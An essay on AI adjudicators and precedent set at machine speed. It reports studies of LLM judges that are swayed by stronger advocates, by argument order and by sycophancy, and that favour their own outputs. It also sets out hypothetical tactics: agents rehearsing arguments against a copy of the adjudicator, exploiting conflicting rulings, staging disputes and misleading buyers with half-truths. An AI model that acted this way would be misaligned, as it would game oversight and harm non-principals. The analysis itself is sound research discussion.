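Varying the facts of a case would test an opinion's reasons better than persuasiveness alone. If the opinion says that a hidden defect decided the case, the result should change when the defect is in plain view, and should stay the same when only the parties' names or the order of argument change. An AI adjudicator could run hundreds of these variations before publishing a ruling, which a human judge can't do because she would remember her earlier answers. If the opinion passed, later readers could rely on its reasons to predict what the adjudicator would do, though the reasons might still be bad ones.

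*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) ran something close to Volokh's test. It gave several AI models of that year the exam taken by candidates for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The exam consists of a knowledge test followed by a written judgment. The models did satisfactorily on the knowledge test, but none passed the written judgment, which is the part that matters for precedent. When a model marked the papers, its marks often differed from those of the official examiners, so a panel of AI systems could not simply replace Volokh's experts. One specialised exam is limited evidence, and newer models may well pass.

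### When the better advocate wins

Adjudicators hear arguments from people who want to win. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These findings may not apply to adjudication, because deciding a dispute after hearing both sides is a different task from choosing whether to donate, and the adjudicator may itself be an AI system.

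Suttle and Lillis tested that arrangement directly. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides of the 15 appeals. Twenty models or settings acted as judges, and each read one argument per side, written by different advocates. Sides were assigned at random, so stronger advocates should have won half the time if skill made no difference. They typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The table gives results for five of the judges.

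| AI judge | Better advocate's win rate in the most unequal pairing | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Changed its decision after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 90% | 16% | 76% |
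| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano, in the last row, gave the better advocate the smallest advantage, but this doesn't show that it judged independently. It changed the winner in most trials when the order was reversed, and one-sided arguments usually changed its decision. Suttle and Lillis conclude that such a model can't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so its decisions are closer to random.

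A good judge should respond to better arguments, so the better advocate should have some advantage. Suttle and Lillis tested whether substance contributed to this advantage by having each of two advocate models argue against a copy of itself, with one copy given a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. This suggests that legal content made some difference, and the rest of the advantage may come more from presentation.

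No human judges decided the same cases in the trials, so the trials don't show that people are harder to sway. The problem would partly disappear if both sides had equally able agents, but it would return if a large seller could afford a stronger model than its buyers. Even if that seller won only 58 per cent of evenly balanced disputes, its wins would, if rulings bind, become the norm for sellers and buyers whose agents were equally matched.

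Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 per cent of trials when it saw a one-sided argument against a decision it had reached, but no record of having reached it. When the prompt included its earlier decision, the rate rose to 55 per cent. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when shown its earlier decision. An adjudicator that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be too ready to abandon its own precedents at the request of a single party, which is a good reason never to hear such a request without someone to oppose it.

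### An adjudicator built on a party's model

A few companies make most of the strongest models, so the adjudicator in the flat sale could easily run on the same model as the seller's agent. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gives a reason to avoid this. Models in the study summarised news articles and then scored the summaries. They tended to rate their own summaries above those of others, even where people saw no difference in quality, and the preference grew with a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

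Marking summaries is very different from deciding a lawsuit. Suttle and Lillis's results also suggest that self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is not the main reason advocates succeed. GPT-5.1 was their most persuasive advocate and also served as a judge. If self-preference explained most of its success, the two GPT-5.1 judges should have shown the largest effect, but DeepSeek's models showed a much larger one.

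A shared model may do more harm by letting an agent rehearse. Before submitting its argument, the seller's agent could write 20 versions and test each on its own copy of the adjudicator's model. If each version has an independent 20 per cent chance of winning, at least one will win in rehearsal almost 99 per cent of the time, and the agent can submit that one. It could do the same before the sale, trying misleading answers until it found one the adjudicator would excuse. The buyer's agent can rehearse too, but only after the buyer discovers the damp.

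An adjudicator built on the same model as the agent would also share the agent's blind spots. Liu and colleagues' model failed to recognise most of its own loopholes, and it might miss them as an adjudicator too.

Legal systems could require an adjudicator from a developer with no connection to either party, or choose one at random after both sides have committed to their arguments. Either would make it harder for the parties to rehearse. But if models differ as much as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did over breach of contract, a random choice makes the outcome depend on which model is picked. A panel of three different models reduces that problem. If each is wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Models trained on much the same text will share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

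### AI arbitrators in use today

Courts have so far used AI mostly as an aid. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture, a majority of US federal judges report using it in some way. One appeals judge consulted a model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that any project to create a robot judge for small claims existed, although the country is often said to have one.

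Private arbitration has gone further, because parties can agree by contract to let almost anyone decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes argued entirely on documents, so it doesn't have to decide which witness is telling the truth. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it and takes responsibility for the result. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes the work of Bridget McCormack, the former chief justice of Michigan who heads the association. Her system would make mistakes, as judges do, but it would never run short of time for its cases.

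Human review protects the parties only if the reviewer examines the draft carefully. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn that judges who use language models without guidance may rely on them uncritically, and argue that the software's design affects how much they do. A fluent award with one recommended outcome does little to prompt a second look. Reviewers can examine the draft more closely if the software also shows them the best argument for each side and whether the result changed when the arguments were presented in a different order.

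A rival, Arbitrus, removes the human altogether. Its makers claim in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. The paper is openly a sales pitch, and its claim about quality needs independent testing. The makers expect such services to compete with public courts and gradually reduce the importance of central government.

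Neither service makes precedent in the sense used here. An arbitration award ordinarily binds only the parties to it, and most commercial awards remain private, so later parties couldn't follow them. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, courts can set an award aside for reasons such as corruption or evident bias, but not merely because the arbitrator misread the law. That limited review is tolerable when a mistake affects one construction contract, but it would be much less so if the mistaken ruling also bound everyone in later construction disputes.

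Companies could change this by contract. A property website might require every buyer and seller to accept an AI arbitrator and to treat its published awards as binding in later sales. This would be the simplest route to AI-made precedent because it needs no legislation. Arbitration depends on consent, though, so the website could bind the buyer of the flat, who accepted its terms, but not the neighbour whose wall lets in the damp. Many of the people whom constraints on agents are meant to protect will not have agreed to any such terms.

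## What would happen if precedent accumulated at machine speed?

Settlements create no precedent, and Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, point out that trials that decide only disputed facts add little. The supply of precedent would therefore depend on how often agents took a question of law to a ruling, however fast AI adjudicators worked.

### Cheaper trials and fewer settlements

Such rulings could become much more common. Thompson (2026) argues in *Hyperlaw* that AI will change how quickly judge-made law evolves by making legal work cheap. Lawyers could afford to write contracts that cover more of what might go wrong, which would reduce disputes. But going to court would also be cheaper, so people would take less care over their contracts and settle fewer of their disputes.

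Only the second effect applies where there is no contract, as when damp spreads into a flat from a neighbour's wall. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, expects precedent to change fastest in such cases. Where there is a contract, the balance between the two effects varies. Thompson predicts less litigation over large building projects, where almost any gap in the contract is expensive, and more over mass-produced consumer goods.

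The claim about settlement comes from a standard economic model. Suppose a buyer claims 100,000 for hidden damp. Let

- J be the award if she wins
- B be her agent's forecast of the chance that she wins
- S be the forecast by the seller's agent of that same chance
- C be the two sides' costs of a trial, added together.

The buyer expects a trial to bring her BJ minus her own costs, and accepts any settlement worth at least that. The seller expects to lose SJ plus his own costs, and pays any settlement up to that amount. Some settlement suits both when

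(B − S)J ≤ C

The parties settle when their joint costs are at least as large as the gap between their forecasts of the award. Suppose the buyer's agent puts her chance of winning at 60 per cent and the seller's agent puts it at 50 per cent, so that their forecasts of the award differ by 10,000.

| Trial cost for each side | Least the buyer accepts | Most the seller pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
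| 15,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 | They settle |
| 1,000 | 59,000 | 51,000 | They go to trial |

Making the loser pay both sides' costs, as English courts usually do, doesn't change either result.

Current evidence does not show AI cutting legal costs enough for the parties in the example to go to trial, which they would do only if the cost fell below 5,000 each. Thompson cites one study in which AI sped up legal tasks by 12 to 32 per cent, and another in which it raised law students' productivity by as much as 130 per cent. Even if each side's 15,000 went entirely on lawyers' time, the larger improvement would cut it only to about 6,500, and the parties would still settle. Agents that did all the work themselves could easily bring the cost below 5,000.

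Abramowicz (2026) also lists "the reappearing trial" among the effects of higher legal productivity. But the newsletter AI as Normal Technology questions whether AI will make legal services cheaper. If both sides spend the savings on longer arguments, each may still pay 15,000.

Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, nonetheless warns in *AI and Civil Justice* of a "tsunami" of small and medium claims from people without lawyers. He observes that an AI platform can draft a claim in seconds, while judges and court staff take far longer just to read it. The civil courts of England and Wales used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but they lost it in the pandemic. He concludes that the courts will have to use AI themselves.

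### When both agents forecast the same result

Thompson acknowledges that AI may also change the parties' forecasts, but he leaves this out of his model. If the two forecasts match, the parties settle no matter how cheap a trial is.

Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, models a prediction that removes most of the uncertainty about a trial. A party that bought the prediction would reveal it if it was favourable, so the other side could infer from silence that it was unfavourable. Since both would then know the outcome, Gans finds that they settle without buying the prediction. But if they start with different beliefs, they have to buy and use it to resolve the difference.

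The number of trials therefore depends on whether costs or disagreements shrink faster. With joint costs of 2,000, the parties to the damp claim settle if their forecasts are within two percentage points of each other. With joint costs of 20, the forecasts must be within 0.02 points. Two agents might agree that closely if they ran on the same model and had the same documents, but probably not otherwise. If they disagree only because the seller is hiding photographs, a trial may uncover the photographs without settling any question of law.

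Landes and Posner describe how litigation normally replenishes precedent. When a new statute leaves people uncertain, they disagree about how courts will rule, so they litigate, and the rulings reduce the uncertainty. Precedents also go out of date. In a sample of US federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975, half the citations to courts other than the Supreme Court were to decisions less than 4.3 years old, partly because courts were producing more precedents every year. If agents changed their tactics every week, precedents might stay useful for only months.

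The process works only if uncertain parties make different forecasts, and equally able agents could make the same one. Suppose nobody knows whether standard advice to commission a survey is misleading. Both agents put the buyer's chance of winning at 50 per cent and settle for about 50,000, and the next thousand pairs of agents do the same. The question stays open, although everyone would benefit from an answer.

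Precedent is what economists call a public good, because people who paid nothing for a ruling can still use it. If a ruling on survey advice saved 10,000 later buyers and sellers 20 each, it would be worth 200,000 to them, but the parties who paid for the trial would receive none of it. Landes and Posner note that most litigants don't expect to face the same issue again, so the precedent is of no use to them. Landes and Posner also consider subsidising litigation or paying litigants a royalty whenever a later party cites their case.

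Private adjudicators have little reason to fill the gap. Landes and Posner (1978) explain in *Adjudication as a Private Good* that a private judge who gives useful reasons helps her competitors for free, and may reduce demand for her own services by making the law clearer. She also has a reason to keep her standards vague, because a party certain to lose under a clear rule would refuse to appear before her. The property website with its own AI arbitrator could avoid such refusals, since its users accept the arbitrator before any dispute arises. But if the arbitrator's owner charged by the case and the arbitrator's rulings bound everyone on the site, confusing rulings would bring in more fees.

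### Would faster law be better law?

Where agents do disagree, fast adjudication could settle the dispute and give other agents a precedent within hours. Suppose a seller's agent sends 4,000 pages of records about damp an hour before the deadline. The buyer's agent complains at once, an AI adjudicator rules that morning, and every other agent has read the ruling by the afternoon. By contrast, the appeal over Perplexity's shopping agent took nine months. Thompson notes that the common law took decades to adjust to railways, and suggests that a faster system might adjust to driverless cars in a decade or less. AI adjudicators could answer many of the legal questions within days, but only after the accidents that raise them had happened.

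Thompson also argues that cheaper litigation would speed up Rubin and Priest's mechanism, moving accident law towards efficient rules faster. In the earlier example, where judges toss a coin, that mechanism kept the good rule in force 75 per cent of the time.

Making all challenges 1,000 times as frequent would not change that share, because it depends only on how much more often people challenge the bad rule than the good one. Starting from a bad rule, the law would reach the good one in about two and a half days on average, instead of nearly seven years. But it would also switch between the two rules about 75 times a year, instead of once every 13 years. Stricter precedent would reduce the number of switches but make bad rules last longer. Fast courts would benefit more from better judgment than from more speed. If judges chose the good rule nine times out of ten, it would be in force 96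 per cent of the time at either speed.

An agent can keep up with 75 changes a year, but a builder who has damp-proofed a wall one way can't rebuild it after each change. Thompson warns that investors may hold back from worthwhile projects if the law changes too quickly. He expects some people to avoid the courts by writing thorough contracts, and others to present contract disputes as accident claims to benefit from the faster-changing law. In *Changing All the Time*, Norum compares the common law to a sequoia that slowly adds rings, and fears that AI could end people's part in the law's growth.

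### A thousand panels at once

Suppose 1,000 panels of AI adjudicators work around the clock and spend ten minutes on each dispute. Each panel would make 144 rulings a day, for a total of 144,000. By comparison, Brazilian judges, who face a backlog of about 80 million cases, average nine decisions a working day, according to a study that Briggs cites. Consistency among the AI panels could quickly become a problem, because a panel deciding a case can't see what the other 999 are about to rule.

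A set of 10,000 rulings on a single constraint, such as "an agent must not mislead a non-principal", contains about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million conflicts, there are about 50 conflicts. Doubling the number of rulings would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, so 20,000 rulings would contain about 200 conflicts.

Fifty conflicts between rulings would hardly matter to someone who looked up a ruling at random, but an agent looking for loopholes would search for all of them and rely on whichever ruling in each pair suited its principal.

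Software could compare each ruling with all the earlier ones before publication, but it would miss conflicts between rulings that different panels were making at the same time. If the 10,000 rulings came in ten rounds of 1,000, about 5 million pairs and about five of the 50 conflicts would involve rulings from the same round. Publishing the rulings one by one, with a last check before each, would catch these conflicts too.

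False alarms are harder to deal with. A checker that wrongly flagged one harmless pair in 10,000 would report about 5,000 false conflicts along with the 50 real ones. A single higher panel spending ten minutes on each report could resolve the real conflicts in under nine hours, but it would need 35 days to go through all the reports. Checking pairs would also miss combinations like the three rulings that recreated the loophole in the flat sale, since no two of those contradicted each other. Catching such combinations would mean checking groups of three, and 10,000 rulings contain about 167 billion of them.

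In 1978, Landes and Posner described a similar problem: they thought competing private judges would produce a bewildering number of inconsistent precedents. They compared the benefit of a single source of precedent to that of standard electrical sockets and railway gauges. Human legal systems usually get this consistency from a supreme court.

Running every panel on one model would be an easier way to make them agree. However, the panels would then share that model's biases, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that such a "legal monoculture" would be brittle. Without the 50 conflicts, it would also be harder to tell that a panel had made a mistake.

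### Mistakes that harden early

Panels can issue rulings faster, but the harm from a mistaken ruling takes just as long to appear. Suppose an adjudicator decides in August that stock advice to commission a survey is never misleading. A house buyer ignores the advice that week and doesn't discover the damp it concealed until the paint blisters in November. In those three months the panels make about 13 million rulings. Some apply the August ruling to cars and insurance, others add exceptions to it, and agents write contracts that depend on it. By the time the buyer can show that the August ruling was a mistake, overruling it would upset thousands of people who relied on it.

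The later rulings may also make the first one look better than it is. Landes and Posner explain that a long line of decisions carries more authority than a single one because it combines the experience of many judges who have heard many lawyers. But if 400 panels follow the August ruling because it binds them, their agreement adds no evidence that it was right.

### Choosing which cases become law

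The firm that sells 1,000 flats a year can choose which disputes reach a ruling. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), a study of the US legal system, calls such parties "repeat players", in contrast to "one-shotters", who rarely go to court. A repeat player can settle a case that might set a bad precedent and fight one that is likely to set a good one.

Suppose 100 buyers complain about stock survey advice, and adjudicators would decide 50 cases for each side if they heard them all. The firm's agent settles the 80 cases in which the buyer has the best evidence, fights the other 20 and wins 17. Later adjudicators find 17 rulings for sellers and three for buyers, even though the 100 complaints would have split evenly.

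Parties have used settlements to keep questions away from the US Supreme Court. The Court twice agreed to decide whether the Fair Housing Act covers policies that harm minorities without intent to discriminate, but the parties ended those cases, in 2012 and 2013, before it could rule. Supporters of this kind of liability feared at the time that they would lose. In 2015 the Court decided the question in a third case and upheld the liability by five votes to four. Steering which cases reach the courts can also serve people with little power. Lawyers for the NAACP, the US civil rights organisation, chose their school segregation cases carefully for years before they won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

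AI agents could steer precedent in thousands of disputes at once and estimate what each ruling would be worth to their principal. In the United States, repeat players already bring a large share of civil cases. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* reports that debt collection suits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, when they made up a quarter of all civil cases. Buyers who pooled their money could refuse to settle the strongest cases, but someone would have to compensate those who turned down good settlement offers.

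Agents could also stage disputes. A seller's agent might arrange for a friendly buyer to bring a weak claim and argue it badly. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to wartime rent control because the landlord had arranged for a tenant to sue him at no expense to the tenant. Adjudicators with ten minutes for each dispute might not notice such an arrangement, especially if the two principals had no visible connection.

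Testing an AI adjudicator on old cases would not reveal how easily agents could steer it. Blass argues in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* that automated judges would probably change how people interact with the legal system. An adjudicator could match human judges on every past case and still produce different law, because agents would bring it a different selection of cases.

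### Ways to slow precedent down

The bluntest remedy is to limit filing. Thompson expects overwhelmed courts to raise their fees or tighten the rules on who may sue. In the damp claim, a trial fee of 10,000 would raise the joint cost from 2,000 to 12,000, and the parties would settle again. But fees keep out people who can't afford them, whether or not their disputes raise an important question. Briggs opposes using fees to limit the number of claims and cites *Unison*, the 2017 case in which the UK Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees after claims had fallen by about two thirds.

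A legal system could instead let anyone bring a dispute but make few rulings binding. US federal appeals courts, whose caseloads grew rapidly from the 1960s, now mark more than four-fifths of their opinions as non-precedential. If only one in 1,000 of the 144,000 daily rulings set precedent, there would be 144 binding rulings a day. If each person read 20 rulings a day, seven or eight people could read all the binding ones, whereas reading all 144,000 would take 7,200 people. The other rulings would still affect conduct, because agents would use them to predict what adjudicators will do.

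A waiting period would give people time to find mistakes. The August ruling could bind the parties at once and everyone else only after a few months, unless somebody successfully objected. The right delay depends on how long the harm takes to appear. It might be a week for the 4,000 pages and a winter for damp. During the delay, other sellers could keep using a tactic that an adjudicator had already condemned. One answer is to treat the published ruling as a warning, so that a seller who ignores it has to compensate buyers if the ruling later becomes binding.

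A point of law could also become binding only after several adjudicators have reached the same view. Some countries with codified law have a doctrine called *jurisprudence constante*, under which a consistent line of decisions carries weight that a single decision lacks. Caputo suggests it might be worth exploring for AI alignment. Mexican law long required five consecutive rulings to the same effect before they bound lower courts. If each panel is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the first five are all wrong is one in 100,000. If the panels all share one model's errors, that chance is still 10 per cent.

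The five-ruling requirement would also make steering easier. After four rulings against sellers, the firm could settle every further dispute it expected to lose, so there might never be a fifth. One remedy is to let adjudicators publish a ruling after the parties have settled. The English Court of Appeal decided in *Prudential Assurance v McBains Cooper* (2000) that it could do so where the parties had settled after seeing the draft judgment. To limit steering, panels would also have to reach their five decisions without following one another.

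Human reviewers could check a random sample. Fifty people could read 1,000 rulings a day, and if 1 per cent of rulings were seriously wrong, they would see about ten of the bad ones each day. That would be enough to estimate the error rate within a few weeks. But they would have only a one in 144 chance of seeing any particular ruling, so they would do better to spend much of their time on the rulings that agents consult most.

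Briggs doubts that a judge who only reviews drafts by an AI system would keep her skills, or that the public would feel a human had decided the case. He thinks how far AI should replace judges is a democratic question. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if they might lose their home. Binding precedent would make it hard to keep such cases separate, because a robot's ruling on what counts as misleading the buyer of a kettle could also decide the case of someone who had bought a damp flat.

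## How can a code and an adjudicator share the work, and who has the last word?

A legislature with the power to intervene could stop a robot's ruling about a kettle from deciding a dispute over a damp flat. In nearly every legal system, the legislature and the courts can correct each other to some extent. Systems differ in who deals with a gap in the rules first and how hard it is for anyone else to undo the result.

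### Short statutes that judges fill in

The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, the ban covers almost any contract, since a promise to sell a flat to one buyer stops the seller from selling it to another. In *Standard Oil* (1911), the Supreme Court decided that the Act reached only unreasonable restraints. Judges have since ruled that some practices, such as price-fixing between competitors, are always unlawful, and that others need a full inquiry into their effects.

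Congress can override any of these rulings but rarely does, so a bad one can last. In 1911 the Court also held that a manufacturer could never set a minimum price for shops that resold its goods. Many economists came to think such minimum prices sometimes help customers. The Court did not replace the blanket ban with a case-by-case inquiry until *Leegin* (2007), by five votes to four.

The United Kingdom's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 leaves even more to judges. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, things a person can possess and rights a person can enforce in court, and a crypto-token fits neither comfortably. Under the Act, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither kind. The Act doesn't specify which digital things qualify. The Law Commission, which proposed it, thought judges could draw that boundary better case by case.

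A legislature could treat the flat sale the same way, by enacting that "a statement is not outside the ban on falsehoods merely because each sentence in it is true". That would remove the seller's best argument without defining half-truths. But such a statute protects nobody until somebody sues, and the first few rulings may matter more than the statute's wording.

### Who decides when the code is silent?

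The Swiss Civil Code, in force since 1912, combines detailed provisions with a general instruction for cases they don't cover. Under article 1, a judge who finds no applicable provision follows customary law. If there is none, she applies the rule she would make as a legislator, guided by established scholarship and case law. She therefore has to consider every case to which her rule would apply, although she has only two parties in front of her and can't commission a survey.

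It is hard to decide whether there is a gap. Swiss courts distinguish a true gap from a "qualified silence", where the legislature left something out on purpose. The seller's agent would argue that the drafters banned falsehoods and deliberately left half-truths alone. The buyer could also turn to article 2, which denies protection to the manifest abuse of a right. Its role in private law is roughly that of a general anti-avoidance rule in tax law.

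Revolutionary France sent questions about what a statute meant to the legislature because the revolutionaries distrusted judges, whose predecessors had obstructed royal reforms. A law of August 1790 told courts to consult the legislature when they thought a statute needed interpreting, a procedure called the *référé législatif*. A second law that year made referral compulsory if the highest court had annulled two judgments in a case and a third court decided it the same way.

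Judges used optional referral to the legislature so freely that cases stalled. It also made legislators rule on pending disputes between particular people. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code of 1804, argued that legislators were as easy to mislead as a court and, unlike a judge, answered to nobody for the result. Article 4 of the code made it an offence for a judge to refuse to decide because the law was silent or obscure. Compulsory referral survived in altered forms until 1837, when France gave its highest court the final say on points of law. Prussia's law commission had failed in much the same way.

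AI adjudicators would make referral even less workable, because they could send a parliament questions much faster than it could debate them. A seller's agent that gained from delay would also have an incentive to claim that the law was in doubt.

### Tidying up case law, and revising old statutes

A legal system can let rulings accumulate and have somebody condense them from time to time. The Roman emperor Justinian did this with the writings of jurists. By his own account, his commission reduced about three million lines to 150,000 in the *Digest*, which he gave the force of law in 533. He forbade lawyers to cite the originals and told judges to bring any remaining doubts to him.

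The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has published Restatements of US case law since the 1930s. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it. The Institute does more than report existing law. In 1965 it included a section making sellers liable for dangerously defective products even if the sellers hadn't been careless. Few courts had gone that far at the time, but most states followed within about fifteen years.

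A restatement might catch loopholes that no single ruling reveals. Someone who had to put the three rulings on damp, survey advice and August viewings into one paragraph would probably notice that together they let a seller conceal damp again. But whoever writes the paragraph gains a good deal of influence without being elected, and agents get a new text to search for loopholes.

In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, proposed that courts should be able to revise outdated statutes as they would revise outdated precedents. He was concerned with statutes that a legislature would no longer pass but, through inertia, has not repealed. The legislature could re-enact the old version if it still wanted it, but if it did nothing, the court's revision would stand.

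Calabresi later became a federal appeals judge and tried something similar. In *Quill v. Vacco* (1996), he voted to strike down New York's ban on assisted suicide, which dated to 1828, while leaving open whether the state could enact it again. The Supreme Court upheld the ban the next year, and US courts have not openly claimed the general power he proposed.

The proposal is more attractive for AI agents, whose tactics could make a constraint obsolete within months. But an adjudicator with the power to revise a statute could use it to help sellers as well as buyers. The firm that sells 1,000 flats a year would soon argue that the duty to hand over damp records had outlived its purpose. A legislature could let adjudicators extend constraints but not relax them. Constraints that were too strict would then pile up until the legislature dealt with them.

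### A registry of machine case law

Proposals for AI agents combine the same elements. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes an economy of AI agents that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can quietly alter. Separate bodies would make the rules, carry out the work and judge disputes. The judging body would keep a searchable precedent registry of past disputes, rulings and reasons, and anyone who contested an AI ruling could appeal to humans.

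Ruan illustrates this with an invented dispute. An agent holds up a €340,000 payment to a Brazilian trading firm because of an unfavourable news report from 2023, and the firm objects that it has since fixed the problem. Three people have 72 hours to decide. They find that the agent applied its written rule correctly, but that the rule was too strict because it made no exception for problems a firm had fixed. They release the payment, enter the ruling in the registry and recommend an amendment, which takes effect after a further 48-hour review and several checks.

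In this arrangement, a precedent fills the gap only until the code is amended. This division of labour is appealing because the dispute reveals the problem and the amendment puts the solution where every agent will look for it. In the dispute over the flat, a panel could decide for the buyer on the third day and have a clause on half-truths in force within a week or so.

Nobody has shown that the proposal works. The registry and the appeals are still plans, the paper has not been peer reviewed, and its author belongs to the foundation behind the platform. One of the three people on the invented panel also works for the company that held up the payment. Ruan openly discusses the weakest point, the human board at the top. The board may face too many questions, many of them too technical for its members, who come from the foundation and would make some decisions that affect its money. One suggested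 remedy is to delegate routine amendments to committees of AI agents, which would reduce the board's workload but give some of its power to the systems it oversees.

*Governance by Design* (2026) calls for a similar registry, appeals and a human panel, and suggests using jurors who put down a deposit. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes a system that developers have already built with such jurors, Aragon Court. People deposit digital tokens to become eligible as jurors, and those who deposit more are more likely to be picked. The system enforces the majority's decision. When the paper was written, the court had resolved fewer than 50 disputes, and a rich party could improve its chances by buying tokens.

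### Checking each act before it happens

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing most of the judging before an agent acts. Each agent operates under a mandate from its principal and under contracts with the parties it deals with. These are written in ordinary language, and some clauses are also written as code. A separate program checks every legally significant act against them, then allows it, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person, or forwards it to the central system that holds the current records.

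A precise clause, such as a spending limit, runs as code, so anyone can repeat the check later and get the same result. A vague one, such as a ban on misleading customers, goes to an evaluator, either a person or an AI model, that the parties have chosen in advance. The contracts also refer to the relevant statutes and court decisions. If a higher court overrules a decision, the check treats this like an amendment to a statute and applies the new law to the agent's next act. The design therefore delivers both codes and case law to agents quickly, but somebody else still has to make them. For now, though, most official registers don't announce amendments in a form that software can read.

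The clauses don't restrain anything their drafters left out. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that respects its spending limit and deals only with approved firms while its pricing misleads customers. A coded clause for the flat could likewise confirm that the seller's agent sent the guarantee and miss the half-truth. An evaluator might catch it, but if the evaluator is unsure, the question goes to the person responsible for the agent. That person is the seller, who gains from the misleading answer. The buyer's agent runs its own check, but without the photographs it has no grounds to object.

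The evidence for such checks comes from a simpler system. Blycha and colleagues cite a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a layer of fixed rules around four leading models that gave advice for governments. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses. But the system checked single answers, and its developers excluded agents from their recommendations.

### A special venue for disputes about agents

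The policy writer Dean Ball would rather build on existing case law. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024, he argues that nobody could design a complete legal framework for agents from scratch. He would begin with agency law, the part of the common law that covers when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. In his example, a man moving someone's furniture stops to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket, and hits a car. Only the tape was part of the job, so it is debatable whether the employer should pay. Courts have a lot of experience deciding such questions.

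Ball would treat an AI agent as a tool and hold its user responsible, unless the agent went far outside its "employment". The user's instructions, the developer's instructions and the user agreement would define that employment. Disputes would go to a new kind of court or arbitration, perhaps with AI assistance, and the loser could appeal to the ordinary civil courts. He calls the idea speculative and leaves the venue's design for later, so it's unclear who would appoint the adjudicators or whether their rulings would be binding.

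Agency law would settle whom the buyer of the flat could sue, but not the harder question of whether the answer about the guarantee was wrongful. Specialist courts also have a mixed record with standards. The US Federal Circuit has heard nearly all patent appeals since 1982. It took decades for an appeal to a general court to correct how the Federal Circuit decided whether an invention was "obvious". The Supreme Court rejected its test as too rigid in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007).

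| Mixture | Who makes the norm | Who fills a gap | Who can reverse that, and how fast | The flat sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short statute | Legislature, in broad terms | Courts | Higher courts or the legislature, in months to decades | Buyer wins if the court finds the answer misleading |
| Swiss article 1 | Legislature, in detail | The judge, as if legislating | Higher courts on appeal, or the legislature by amendment | Buyer wins if the silence on half-truths is a gap |
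| *Référé législatif* | Legislature | Legislature | Only the legislature, at its own pace | Buyer waits for an answer |
| Restatement | Courts | Courts, then the restaters | Courts can depart from it at once, unless it has the force of law | Later buyers get a clearer rule |
| Calabresi's proposal | Legislature | Courts, which may also revise the text | Legislature, by re-enacting it | Buyer may win if the court updates the ban |
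| Machine case-law registry | The platform's governing bodies | AI adjudicators or a human panel, in 72 hours in the example | Human board, or an amendment within days | Panel rules, then the code changes |
| Check before each act | The parties' contracts, plus existing law | A chosen evaluator or responsible person | The parties by agreement, or a court afterwards | The check may stop the answer if an evaluator spots the half-truth |
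| Special venue | Courts, through agency law | The venue | Civil courts, probably in months or years | Seller answers for the agent if the answer was wrongful |

The faster designs in the table save time by letting a platform or the parties decide, which leaves out non-principals such as the neighbour whose wall lets in the damp.

### Consent, or better and cheaper judgment?

However a society combines a code with adjudicators, AI systems would probably do much of the adjudicating. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, argues that courts should not impose machine-made decisions on people who haven't given fully informed consent. He relies on the right to an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" under article 6 of the European Convention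 on Human Rights. He thinks an AI system can probably never be such a tribunal, although he acknowledges that others disagree. He also considers the right to a human judge so deeply rooted that only legislation could remove it.

Vos does not oppose the use of AI in law. He reports that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, apparently 90 per cent of them without human involvement, and he expects people to trust machine decisions once these prove at least as reliable as a judge's. He thinks many people would then choose an answer in minutes, at little or no cost, over a wait of months or years, but he objects to making that choice for them.

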